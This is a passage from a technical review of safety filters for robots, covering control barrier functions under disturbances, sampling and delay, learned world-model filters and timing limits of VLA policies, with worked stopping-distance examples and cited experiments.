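Here $\dot h$ is the control barrier function's rate of change. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains that many filters simplify the calculation by subtracting a fixed allowance from the ordinary condition. The allowance must be at least as large as the loss that any disturbance in $W$ could cause.

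Suppose the car approaching a wall with brakes of 1 m/s² is also subject to an unknown push of up to 0.2 m/s² in either direction. The push can reduce the earlier function $h = 2d - v^2$ at a rate of up to $0.4v$, so the cap on acceleration becomes $u \le -1.2 + h/(2v)$. At the edge of the old safe set, where $h = 0$, the car must brake at 1.2 m/s² or more, which exceeds what its brakes can provide.

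The safe set therefore has to shrink as well. Only 0.8 m/s² of braking is certain, so the right function is $h = 1.6d - v^2$, and the cap becomes $u \le -1 + h/(2v)$. The brakes can satisfy this cap everywhere in the smaller set. At 1 m/s and one metre from the wall, the filter now brakes at 0.7 m/s² instead of 0.5, and the distance the car needs to stop rises from 0.5 m to 0.63 m.

Engineers cannot always find a smaller set that works. The filter for four-legged robots in *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024) includes a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the safety condition, at a high penalty, when no command satisfies it. The robot therefore always receives a command, but the robust guarantee does not cover commands that violate the condition.

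If the push is really 0.5 m/s², the filter still calculates with 0.2 and still gets a safe result, because the real push appears nowhere in the formula. The proof's assumption is now false, so safety is no longer guaranteed, but the filter gives no warning. This doesn't necessarily cause a collision, since the push may come when the car is far from the wall.

If a disturbance exceeds the assumed bound, the remaining protection depends on the filter's design. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) contrasts filters that guarantee nothing beyond that bound with filters whose guarantee weakens gradually. With the gradual kind, a larger disturbance can push the system out of its safe set, but only into a surrounding region whose size designers can calculate. This helps if they have left some clearance around a person or wall.

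Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, simulated the failure with a point mass that had to stay on one side of a line. When brief, strong pushes exceeded the bounds assumed by two versions of a robust filter, both versions let the mass cross the line. In *Dynamic Constraint Reconstruction Based Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2026), an ordinary filter with no allowance for disturbances repeatedly broke its limits on an excavator and a seven-joint arm.

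### Brakes half as strong as assumed

In the earlier example, a wheeled robot moves towards a person at 1.0 m/s, and its monitor triggers braking at 0.47 m, on the assumption that the brakes give 2 m/s². A fully loaded robot may not brake that well. If the brakes exert a fixed force and the cargo weighs as much as the robot, the deceleration halves. A wet floor can also reduce deceleration, because friction limits it to the friction coefficient times gravity, and 2 m/s² requires a coefficient of about 0.2.

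If the robot brakes at only 1 m/s², its braking distance from 1.2 m/s doubles from 0.36 m to 0.72 m. It still covers 0.11 m before the brakes act, so it needs 0.83 m to stop. A robot that starts its response 0.47 m from the person reaches them at 0.85 m/s, with half of its kinetic energy left.

| Actual braking | Distance needed | Speed on reaching the person, if the response starts at 0.47 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
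| 2.0 m/s² | 0.47 m | 0 |
| 1.8 m/s² | 0.51 m | 0.38 m/s |
| 1.5 m/s² | 0.59 m | 0.60 m/s |
| 1.0 m/s² | 0.83 m | 0.85 m/s |

Even a small error in the bound can cause a collision. If the brakes are 10% weaker than assumed, the robot needs 4 cm more room to stop than it has, and it hits the person at 0.38 m/s. The impact is this fast because a robot that brakes steadily still has nearly a third of its initial speed when a tenth of its braking distance remains. The impact would be harder if the fallback also acted late.

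In this accident, the monitor works correctly throughout and commands full braking when its formula requires it. The first sign of trouble is that the robot slows less than predicted, when the fallback is already braking as hard as it can. Nobody notices this unless the engineers have added a separate check for it.

### The price of a bound that covers everything

Engineers can allow for wet floors by assuming weaker brakes. If they assume a deceleration of 1 m/s², a robot moving at 1.0 m/s always keeps 0.83 m from people, even on dry floors where 0.47 m would be enough. Adding more hazards to the bound soon makes the robot unusable. On a 6-degree ramp, gravity accelerates a robot downhill at about 1.03 m/s², so brakes that give 1 m/s² on a wet, level floor cannot stop it on a wet ramp at any distance. A monitor that allows for wet ramps everywhere would therefore prevent the robot from moving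 at all, even on a level, dry floor.

Experiments show a milder form of the same trade-off. The robust filter in the excavator study never violated a limit, but it kept the machine well away from the limits. In So and colleagues' simulations, assuming larger disturbances made the robust filter safer but also made it interfere more.

Part of this loss comes from crude calculation and can be reduced with better methods. Oh and colleagues trained a simulated opponent to find the worst disturbance within the assumed limits, so that the filter would not need a fixed allowance. In tests against such an opponent, a simulated four-legged robot with this filter stayed safe in all 50 trials, compared with 38% of trials under a filter that switched outright to the fallback and 16% without a filter. The switching filter often kept the robot from making progress. These results still depend on the assumed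 disturbance limits, which Oh and colleagues count among the guarantee's operating conditions.

Another option, used by So and colleagues, is to bound the total effort of all disturbances over a run rather than the size of each push. For each state, they calculate the least total effort that could cause a failure while the fallback is in control. If that figure is at least $D$ and the real disturbances add up to less than $D$, the fallback must succeed, because any failure would take at least $D$. In their simulations, this method matched the observed safety of the most cautious robust filters while interfering less. It suits short, hard shoves better than weak brakes, which add to the total for as long as the robot is braking. The proof also relies on the exact figure, which in practice a trained network only approximates.

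### Learning the bound while the robot runs

The first estimate of a bound comes from physics and data sheets. These work well for gravity or a motor's maximum torque, but a data sheet cannot list the friction of every floor the robot might encounter. The robot can measure such quantities as it moves, but it is difficult to use the measurements while keeping the safety proof valid.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, do this by proving safety once, with symbols in place of the unknown numbers. One of their examples is a train that must stop before a fixed point. The rule for when it may accelerate is the same distance formula as for the robot and the person. A command $u$ produces an actual acceleration of $\theta u + \varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown constants. The proof uses only bounds on them, so the braking that the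 train can count on is

$$\underline\theta B - \bar\varphi,$$

where $B$ is the strongest braking command, $\underline\theta$ is a lower bound on $\theta$ and $\bar\varphi$ is an upper bound on $\varphi$. Better measurements raise this figure, and the rule becomes more permissive without a new proof.

On the wheeled robot, $B$ is 2 m/s². If $\varphi$ is zero and $\theta$ is known to lie between 0.5 and 1, the robot can count on 1 m/s² and must allow 0.83 m. Once measurements show that $\theta$ is at least 0.9, it can count on 1.8 m/s² and needs only 0.51 m.

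Each measurement contains noise, so a bound derived from it holds only with some probability. Feng and colleagues give the system a safety budget, the total probability of failure that its users will tolerate, and every new bound uses up part of it. Averaging $n$ independent measurements of equal quality reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. The software must choose which measurements to average without looking at their values, and it may not reuse a measurement in a later cycle. Otherwise it could select readings whose noise makes the brakes appear stronger than they are.

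A second version of the train runs on a track of unknown, changing slope. If the slope's effect on acceleration changes by at most $k$ per metre (the Lipschitz constant), a measurement taken three metres away still gives a valid bound once the software adds $3k$ to it. Averaging many measurements reduces the noise but includes more distant ones, so the best choice of measurements depends on the track and the sensor. Feng and colleagues let a learned policy make that choice, which is safe because every choice it can make yields a valid bound.

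The system provably stays safe for the whole run with a probability of at least one minus the budget, if the environment is "compatible" and the initial bounds are true. In a compatible environment, the real motion follows the model for some value of the unknowns, and the noise follows its assumed distribution.

In tests with trains, a robot crossing a river and aircraft avoiding each other, unprotected learning agents crashed an average of between 94 and 987 times during training, while protected agents never crashed. On one train task, the protected agent scored 7.0 when it could update its bounds and 5.5 when it could not, compared with 8.3 for the unprotected agent. In the river task, the robot had to find a bridge at night, and it never learned to cross when its bounds could not be updated.

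This method could still fail on a wet patch of floor. The software replaces a bound only when a new one is tighter, so a robot that has measured strong braking on a dry floor keeps that figure on a wet one. To cover this case, the designers would have to model friction as varying from place to place, and they would need a limit on how sharply it varies.

### Bounds from recent errors

Conformal prediction sets a bound from past errors without assuming a particular distribution for them. For example, if the bound is the 95th smallest of the last 99 errors, the next error has at most a 5% probability of exceeding it. This holds if the 100 errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

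*Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (Liu, Zhang and Lin, 2026) describes a safety filter used on a seven-joint Franka arm. Software estimates the disturbance from position measurements 1,000 times a second, and the filter adds a margin for the error in that estimate. The error depends on how fast the disturbance can change, which is usually unknown, so Liu and colleagues use a high quantile of the changes in a sliding window of recent measurements.

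In *Unified Disturbance Aware Safe Kinematic Control for Closed-Architecture Robots* (2025), a robot carrying different loads exceeded its safety limit by 0.4 to 0.6 mm when two filters left out the margin for estimation error, and stayed within the limit when they included it.

If the limit on how fast the disturbance changes is known and correct, Liu and colleagues' guarantee always holds. With the conformal estimate, it holds only with a stated probability at each step. At 1,000 steps a second, a 5% chance of a miss at each step allows about 50 misses a second. A miss means only that the estimate of the disturbance may be worse than the filter allowed for, not that the robot has collided with something. The larger worry is that the conformal estimate assumes new data are exchangeable with the data in its window. When a person suddenly grabs the arm, the disturbance changes in a way that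 nothing in the window resembles, so the bound is least reliable when someone is touching the robot.

Some methods make weaker assumptions. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) repeats its statistical test while a simulated robot drives through a maze, and it does not require a known distribution of disturbance sizes. It still assumes a maximum disturbance size and a limit on how quickly the distribution can change.

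### Filters built on learned world models

Some filters use a world model instead of equations of motion. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what will happen after each action. It works on a latent, a list of numbers that an encoder produces by compressing the camera images. Engineers train a second network on the world model's predictions to estimate how safe each latent is, so any error in the predictions can carry over into the safety estimates.

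*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows this with a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. Two earlier filters had warning signals that should have made them more conservative. One trains several predictors and becomes more conservative when their predictions differ, but here they all made the same wrong prediction. The other compares its safety estimate with an updated version of that estimate, but both came from the same faulty world model, so they matched. The car hit an obstacle under both filters.

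Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent with the one the encoder computes from the next image. Their filter draws a ball around the new prediction, with a radius based on recent errors, and searches the ball for the latent with the worst safety value. When the car entered the slippery zone, the errors jumped, the ball grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

They also tested a real Franka arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for 480 runs. In familiar conditions, every filter rescued many of the throws that would have failed. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, their filter and the one based on disagreement still rescued many throws, while the other two mostly failed. With images about two-thirds of a second old, the best of the other filters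 rescued half as many throws as theirs. The extra search took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the other filters needed, but fit within the arm's 15 steps a second.

The accompanying theorem gives a much weaker guarantee than these results might suggest. With the settings for the real arm, it guarantees that in at least 75% of runs, the prediction error exceeds the radius in at most 45% of steps, plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. For a ten-second run, that term is about 11%, so the error could exceed the radius in more than half the steps without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also assumes that the run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, and Cao and Bansal point out that the filter's own rescue moves can break that assumption. They state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

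Conformal calibration can also bound the share of dangerous actions that a filter accepts. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) examines the drawbacks of such a bound. In its simulation, a planner steers a ball through a maze containing one block that only the camera can detect, and the fallback is to brake. The paper compares three filters, each set to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. They differ in where the labels "safe" and "dangerous" enter the training.

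| Where the labels are used | Dangerous actions accepted | Accepted when the block is the danger | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A classifier on the finished world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| The training of the world model itself | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| A separate encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 48% of its runs ended in a collision, compared with about 7% with the separate encoder.

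The world model's encoder had dropped the block from the latent, although the block was visible in the images. To test this, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter on the finished world model produced the same output for both scenes in every pair. The filter with the separate encoder classified both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs.

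All three filters meet the 2% target to within sampling error, but two of them miss more than 10% of the dangers that the block causes. The target is an average over all dangerous actions, most of which involve walls, so the miss rate for a particular kind of danger can exceed 2%. The calibration data also came from random actions. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the bound to the actions a planner proposes for later work, and a learned policy would raise the same problem.

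### From matched equations to a real robot

Jäger and colleagues measured how much of a proof about a robot's equations still holds on the real machine. Their wheeled parcel-delivery robot must stay within 1 m of its planned path. It has two fallback controllers, a slow one that can recover from further out and a faster one, and the monitor can switch between them during a recovery. To provoke failures, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering.

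In 4,000 simulated runs with the same equations as in the proof, it was enough for the monitor to look one decision period, or 0.05 seconds, ahead when it checked a command. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 m. Those equations leave out wheel slip, delays in the motors and limits on acceleration. Jäger and colleagues then tried longer look-aheads in Gazebo, a physics simulator, with slipping wheels and noisy sensors, and on the real robot. These are the results on circular paths:

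| Look-ahead | Largest deviation in Gazebo | Largest deviation of the real robot | Interventions on the real robot that broke the 1 m rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 27 of 48 |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 36 of 58 |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 3 of 129 |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 0 of 70 |

More than half the interventions on the real robot broke the rule with the look-ahead that had worked in every matched simulation. Gazebo predicted the trend correctly, but a look-ahead of half a second, which looked safe in the simulator, was not quite safe on the robot. All three violations at that setting occurred as the monitor, with both fallbacks available, switched directly to the faster one, which the theory allows.

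A longer look-ahead adds a safety margin because the monitor intervenes earlier, which leaves room for slip and delay. But Jäger and colleagues found the 0.75-second look-ahead by trial, and no theorem links that length to a given amount of slip. None of the 70 interventions failed, but if they were independent, a true failure rate of up to about 4% would still be compatible with that result at 95% confidence.

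Jäger and colleagues also let a neural network, trained to imitate a human driver, steer the robot around an urban test track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. Over three runs, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. The network drove well, and the monitor intervened only about once per run, so this was a mild test of the protection. They suggest adding wheel slip, motor delay and acceleration limits to the equations behind the proof, so that engineers could calculate the margin instead of tuning it.

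## Timing: sampling, delay and missed deadlines

The parcel robot needed a longer look-ahead partly because the equations left out the delay in its motors' response. Such a delay can invalidate a guarantee even when every bound on the robot's motion is correct, because the proofs also depend on when the monitor checks and when the fallback acts.

*Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) splits the timing part of a recoverability proof into two problems. The monitor must sample often enough for its decisions to be adequate, and the system must recover from a high risk to a lower one within a set time. The paper's method generates both proofs automatically. On a real robot, several faults can make either proof inapplicable.

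| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling period | Time between two readings of the state. If the monitor checks every reading, this equals the decision period. | At 1 m/s and ten readings a second, a robot moves 10 cm between readings. |
| Delay | Time from a reading to the moment the resulting command acts on the robot | With a delay of 80 ms, the same robot starts to brake 8 cm further on. |
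| Jitter | Variation of the period or the delay from cycle to cycle | If the delay varies between 50 and 110 ms, the point where braking starts varies by 6 cm. |
| Stale observation | A reading that no longer matches the world when the software uses it | A person walking at 1.5 m/s is 30 cm away from where an image 0.2 s old shows them. |
| Missed deadline | A result that arrives later than the proof allows | The robot keeps executing the old command for another period. |

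A faster camera shortens the sampling period but leaves the delay unchanged. It could deliver a hundred images a second, each 0.2 seconds old. A constant delay is easier to handle than a varying one, because software can predict where the robot will be when a command takes effect. The reaction time in the stopping-distance formula has to cover the worst combination of these effects.

### Between two checks

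The barrier condition was derived for a filter that updates its command continuously, but a digital filter computes a command and holds it for a whole sampling period. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) point out in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* that meeting the condition only at the sampling times does not guarantee safety.

The car approaching a wall shows why. The car can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s², and its barrier function is $h = 2d - v^2$. Suppose the designer chooses $\alpha(h) = 20h$, which lets the car keep its speed until it is close to the edge of the safe set. The filter then limits acceleration to $u \le -1 + 10h/v$. At 1 m/s and 0.60 m from the wall, $h$ is 0.2 and the limit is 1 m/s², so the filter accepts full acceleration.

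A filter that updated continuously would start lowering the cap at once, but one that runs ten times a second lets the car accelerate for 0.1 seconds before the next check. By then, the car is 0.495 m from the wall and moving at 1.1 m/s, so it needs 0.605 m to stop. Even braking as hard as it can, it hits the wall at 0.47 m/s.

The usual response is to run the filter faster. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020) simulates a Segway that has to stay within half a metre of a fixed point. With the ordinary barrier condition, it did so at 40 updates a second but failed at 20.

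Faster updates reduce how far the system can overshoot the safe set, but they don't guarantee that it stays inside. In *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023) prove that if the dynamics are smooth and bounded, a short enough sampling period keeps the overshoot within any positive limit the designer chooses. In their simulation of one car following another, which started exactly at the edge of the safe set, the ordinary filter broke the distance rule at every sampling rate they show. They guarantee that the system stays inside the set by adding a correction to each command that pushes the system away from the edge. This works only if the command can influence $h$ everywhere on the edge and the sampling is still fast enough.

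### A margin for the whole period

Another way to restore the guarantee is to enforce a stricter barrier condition at each sample, so that the original condition still holds at the end of the period. Let $c(x, u)$ be the left-hand side of the original condition, which is the rate of change of $h$ plus $\alpha(h)$.

The filter reads the state $x_k$, chooses a command $u_k$ and holds it for a period $T$. It needs $c$ to stay at or above zero throughout. Breeden and colleagues' argument has three steps:

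1. Let $M$ be the greatest speed at which the state can change under any allowed command. Within one period, the state moves at most $TM$ away from $x_k$.
2. Let $\ell$ be a Lipschitz constant for $c$, the most that $c$ can change per unit of distance under any allowed command. During the period, $c$ can therefore fall by at most $\ell\,T M$.
3. If the filter accepts only commands with $c(x_k, u_k) \ge \ell\,T M$, then $c$ cannot fall below zero before the next sample.

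The continuous condition then holds at every moment, so the ordinary proof applies. The constant $\ell$ is the sum of three terms, one each for the motion without a command, the effect of the command and the function $\alpha$. A steep $\alpha$, like the one in the car's accident, requires a larger margin.

For the car, $M$ is the speed of the whole state, which includes velocity as well as position. If the car never exceeds 1 m/s, its position changes by at most 1 m/s and its velocity by at most 1 m/s², so $M$ is about 1.4. With the gentler $\alpha(h) = h$, $\ell$ is about 6.8, so checking ten times a second requires a margin of 0.97. Full braking only keeps $h$ constant, so the car can meet the stricter condition only while $h$ is at least 0.97. At any speed, the car must therefore stay at least 0.48 m further from the wall than its braking distance. If it gets closer, no command satisfies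 the condition and a fallback must brake.

Half a metre is far more than the car physically needs. Breeden and colleagues also derive a tighter condition, which uses the current rate of change of $h$ to predict its value at the end of the period, so the margin only has to cover how much that rate can change. With this condition, the car needs 1 cm of extra distance at ten checks a second. Checking ten times as often reduces the extra distance tenfold under the simple margin and a hundredfold under the tighter one, because the prediction error grows with the square of the period.

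The choice of margin can determine whether a robot completes its task. In one of the paper's simulations, a vehicle had to drive around an obstacle with ten updates a second. The simple margin, computed once for all states, was 570, and the vehicle turned away from its target. An older formula, in which the error grows exponentially, gave a margin of about $10^{50}$. The tighter margin was 0.13, and only the filters that used it let the vehicle through a corridor 0.3 units wide.

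Both margins depend on bounds on the robot's dynamics. $M$ bounds how fast the state changes, and $\ell$ bounds how sharply the equations vary from one state to another. If a shove makes the state change faster than $M$, the robot can leave the safe set between two on-time checks. A hard impact can change the robot's velocity in less than one period, so an $M$ that covered such impacts would be too large to be useful. Bahati and colleagues list "Bounded Dynamics" among their assumptions and acknowledge that the constants behind a safe sampling period are difficult to find in practice.

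Sensing errors and disturbances widen the gap further. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed, 2023) bounds the distance between the last estimated state and the true state by the measurement error plus the sampling period times the sum of $M$ and a disturbance term. For a robot that moves at up to 1.2 m/s, with a position estimate off by 2 cm and a disturbance that can add 0.1 m/s, a sampling period of 0.1 seconds means the true position can be up to 15 cm from the last estimate.

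Bahati and colleagues avoid most of these constants with an event-triggered filter, which updates its command when the barrier condition is about to fail instead of at fixed times. They prove that some minimum time always passes between updates, which rules out infinitely many updates in a finite time. But something must monitor the condition continuously between updates, and a digital computer doing this has its own sampling period.

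### Commands that take effect late

Sampling more often does not compensate for a delay between the filter's decision and the robot's response. Singletary and colleagues' Segway also failed with the ordinary condition when commands took 30 ms to take effect.

One way to handle delay is to apply the barrier condition to the state in which the command will take effect. The filter predicts this state by storing the commands it has already sent and simulating them from the measured state. Suppose a wheeled robot moves at 1.0 m/s, can brake at 2 m/s², and responds to commands after 0.2 seconds. If the stored commands hold its speed, it travels 0.20 m before a braking command sent now takes effect, then needs 0.25 m to stop, for a total of 0.45 m. If the stored commands accelerate it at 2 m/s², it travels 0.24 m before braking starts and has reached 1.4 m/s, so the total is 0.73 m. A filter that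 does not store its commands must always allow for the longer distance.

The proof requires an accurate model and a known, constant delay. A delay that is not a whole number of periods adds some uncertainty about the state, but the filter can allow for this, and for a limited prediction error, by using a larger margin. Jitter is harder to handle because the filter can no longer predict the state in which its command will take effect. One remedy is to hold back early commands so that every command takes as long as the slowest one, which makes the delay predictable but increases its average.

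The filter cannot use stored commands to predict what other people and objects will do during the delay, so it has to allow for their movement separately. If the person may walk towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, they can cover 0.30 m in those 0.2 seconds.

### Late reaction and weak brakes together

With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the wheeled robot needs 0.47 m to stop for a person who is standing still. SOTER's two-period look-ahead gives a reaction time of 0.3 seconds if the decision period is 150 ms. The robot can then travel 0.39 m and reach 1.6 m/s before the brakes act. Braking from that speed takes another 0.64 m, so the robot needs 1.03 m in total.

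| Reaction time | Actual braking | Distance needed | Speed on reaching the person, if the response starts at 0.47 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 s | 2 m/s² | 0.47 m | 0 |
| 0.1 s | 1 m/s² | 0.83 m | 0.85 m/s |
| 0.3 s | 2 m/s² | 1.03 m | 1.50 m/s |
| 0.3 s | 1 m/s² | 1.67 m | 1.55 m/s |

A late reaction is worse here than weak brakes. The robot hits the person at 1.50 m/s, although it was moving at only 1.0 m/s when its response began. The learned controller drives the robot for most of the 0.47 m, accelerating it in the worst case, and the robot brakes only over the last 8 cm.

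Weak brakes alone add 0.36 m to the distance, and a late reaction alone adds 0.56 m. Together they add 1.20 m, which is 0.28 m more than the sum. Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. The late reaction raises the squared speed from 1.44 to 2.56 m²/s², and the weak brakes double the braking distance at any given speed. They therefore also double the braking distance added by the speed gained during the extra 0.2 seconds, which accounts for the additional 0.28 m. An engineer who tests the two faults separately and adds the results would set the distance at 1.39 m, which is 0.28 m too short.

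### How long recent filters take

A filter for a VLA policy usually has to find the obstacles in camera images before it can check a command. *Your Model Already Knows* reports average times from a workstation with two graphics processors. The policy took 243 ms to produce one action chunk. The filter took 49.3 ms per cycle, just under the 50 ms available at 20 commands a second. Calculating the safe command took 11.4 ms of that cycle, and finding objects and working out which one the robot was reaching for took nearly all the rest.

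A cycle 1.5% slower than the average over 200 steps misses its deadline. A safety proof requires the longest time a cycle can take, which can't be determined from that average.

The policy can keep up because each chunk contains eight motions, which last 400 ms. If it computes the next chunk while the arm executes the current one, the first motion of a chunk starts at least 243 ms after the image it is based on, and the last starts nearly 600 ms after. The filter compensates by locating the obstacles again at every step. In simulations with moving obstacles, 14% to 34% of runs with this filter ended in a collision, depending on the group of tasks, compared with 50% to 90.5% of runs with a filter that located the obstacle only at the start.

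Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, built a filter that accepts its safety rule in words, such as "avoid the wine bottle". Its fast mode replaces an unsafe command with the output of a network trained to act safely. This takes about 43 ms, almost all of it spent processing the images and text. Its slower mode generates up to 200 candidate commands, evaluates them all and picks the acceptable one closest to the original. This takes about 220 ms, more than four times the 50 ms available.

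Tabbara and colleagues used the slow mode for their main experiments, pausing the simulator until the filter finished. They acknowledge that the slow mode could not keep up on a real robot. In the camera-based version of their grasping task, the main controller collided in 76% of runs without a filter, 46% with the slow mode and 44% with the fast one, so the fast mode was no less safe there. But success at stacking three blocks fell from 52% with the slow mode to 33% with the fast one. The slow mode would be less safe on a real arm than in simulation, because the arm would keep moving while the filter ran. The simulated arm can move up to 5 cm per command, or 1 m/s, and at that speed it would travel 22 cm before the filter finished.

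### When the world does not wait

*LIBERO-Dynamic* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests policies in a simulation that keeps running while they compute, advancing by the time each policy needs on a real computer. It uses the 40 tasks of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, and puts the target objects on invisible platforms that move at 3, 6 or 9 cm/s.

Six policies completed between 94.2% and 98.5% of the tasks when the objects were stationary, but between 27.3% and 57.8% when the objects moved. Every policy did worse as the objects sped up.

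Computing time can explain only part of this decline. The six policies needed 56 to 93 ms, which the benchmark rounds up to 100 ms, and even the fastest object moves only 9 mm in that time. The policies had no training on these moving objects, and most execute several motions before they use a new image.

A more detailed test separates the effects better, using one policy that needed 147 ms per chunk. When the arm stood still while waiting for each chunk and executed 16 motions per chunk, its success rate was 2.4 percentage points lower than with instant answers. With two motions per chunk, it was 25.3 points lower, because the arm kept stopping to wait while the object kept moving.

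If the policy computes the next chunk of motions while the arm executes the current one, the arm doesn't have to pause for each computation, but it can run out of motions if the computation takes too long. When the policy replanned after every motion, the arm had nothing to execute for 828 steps per 1,000 executed, and it never completed a task. With six motions per chunk, the gaps disappeared and the success rate peaked at 48.4%. With 16, the rate fell to 39.3%, probably because the arm was following older images. The best chunk length is therefore the shortest that keeps the arm from running out of motions, and it depends on the speed of the computer as well as on the policy.

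The benchmark measures whether the robot completes its task, and a failed grasp doesn't necessarily hurt anyone. But the same method would suit safety filters. If a filter has been tested only in a simulator that pauses while the filter computes, the results don't establish that it would prevent collisions when the obstacle keeps moving.

### A fast filter beneath a slow policy

A slow policy is tolerable if a fast filter checks each motion just before the robot executes it. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) ran both on a laptop processor. The policy took 177 ms to produce ten motions, and the filter took at most 2.2 ms in 99% of steps. A separate program tracked the hazard in the camera image and updated the hazard's position every fifth step.

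In simulation, the filter lowered the share of runs that disturbed the hazard from 65.6% to 27.3%. When someone moved the hazard by hand, a real arm touched it in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it.

Agarwal and Raghunathan treat these reductions as experimental results, not as a guarantee. The proof behind the filter assumes that the hazard stays still and the command changes continuously, but neither is true of the real system. When no safe command exists, the current software executes the policy's original command, so there is no fallback. The 2.2 ms timing figure is not a bound either. The filter exceeds it on one step in a hundred, or about every five seconds at 20 steps a second, and the figure doesn't show by how much.

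A fast filter can also rely on outdated information. Agarwal and Raghunathan varied how often the tracker updated the position of a hazard moving at 5 cm/s. Collisions occurred in 23% to 25% of runs with updates every 0.05 seconds and every second, 28% with updates every two seconds, and 30% with no updates.

This tolerance would not apply to people. The tracker's estimate was already off by about 5 cm, so another few centimetres of motion made little difference. In a separate test, the filter lost 18% of its benefit when the hazard had moved 2.5 cm from its estimated position and 72% when it had moved 5 cm. A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 5 cm in 33 ms, which is less than one step of this system.

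### Plans that expire

A stored plan protects the robot when a calculation finishes late. Black-Box Simplex uses plans that stay safe indefinitely, so a late check can reduce performance but not safety. The method in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) stores a sequence of control laws that is guaranteed to return the system to a region where a backup controller works, even with disturbances. The backup controller then takes over permanently.

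Other plans are valid only for a limited time. *Riemannian Real-Time Optimization for Robotics* (2026) describes a controller that calculates its next command quickly and tests it. If the command fails the test, the controller starts a slower, more reliable calculation and follows a stored plan in the meantime. The proof assumes that the slower calculation finishes before the stored plan expires. If the plan is valid for 0.5 seconds and the calculation takes 0.6 seconds, the robot has no verified command for the last 0.1 seconds.

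In *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026), the main controller runs without a filter. Only the recovery mode needs a proof and an accurate model, and the guarantee holds as long as a certified switch to that mode remains possible. Ensuring safety then means determining how long the system can delay the switch.

Solving the stopping-distance formula for time gives the deadline for the wheeled robot's fallback. At 1.0 m/s and 2 m from the person, the fallback must act within 0.56 seconds. At 1.03 m, it must act within 0.30 seconds. If the brakes give only 1 m/s², these deadlines shrink to 0.37 and 0.15 seconds, so any such deadline is reliable only if the dynamics bounds are correct.

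*Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) proposes doing this conversion in advance. Offline software uses a model of the robot to convert a safe set into a time limit on how long a result remains valid. While the robot runs, the scheduler, the program that decides what the computer runs next, needs only this limit, not the model. It allows for the time a new result takes, can reject a result, and uses a fallback if no valid one arrives. If the offline model is wrong, the time limit is wrong too, and the scheduler cannot detect the error.

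### Enforcing deadlines and allowing for misses

A timing enforcer is a small, trusted timer that blocks the late result and starts the fallback if no approved command has arrived by the deadline. The time limit on the check in Black-Box Simplex works this way. An enforcer needs its own hardware or a guaranteed share of the processor, or the overload that delays the monitor can delay the enforcer too. The fallback needs the same protection. SOTER's simulated drone crashed when its fallback ran late.

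Engineers can also design for a limited number of missed deadlines. A weakly-hard model limits how many deadlines a program may miss within any window of consecutive cycles, for example one in any ten. This is stricter than an average miss rate of 10%, which would allow ten misses in a row once every hundred cycles.

With such a limit, the designer can calculate how much room the robot needs. For the wheeled robot with a decision period of 50 ms, SOTER's two-period look-ahead gives a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, and the robot needs about 0.47 m. Each consecutive check that the monitor misses adds one period. With one miss, the reaction time is 0.15 seconds and the robot needs about 0.60 m. With three in a row, it is 0.25 seconds and the robot needs about 0.88 m.

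These figures assume that the motors keep executing the learned controller's commands after a missed deadline. If the motor controller instead brakes automatically when no approved command arrives, a miss delays the robot rather than increasing its stopping distance. Automatic braking is better for a wheeled robot, but it could make a walking robot fall over.

The limit on misses also needs evidence. A thousand cycles without two consecutive misses do not rule out three in a row in the next thousand. Engineers have to derive the limit from the longest possible running time of every program that shares the processor and the order in which the operating system runs them. The published timings for VLA filters are averages and percentiles, so engineers cannot derive the limit from them.

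## Direct contact: why touching breaks the usual bounds

Until a robot touches something, its motion changes slowly. The wheeled robot's brakes and motors change its speed by at most 2 m/s each second, or 0.1 m/s between two checks of a filter that runs 20 times a second. In an impact, a robot can stop and the contact force can rise and fall between two checks.

### An impact between two checks

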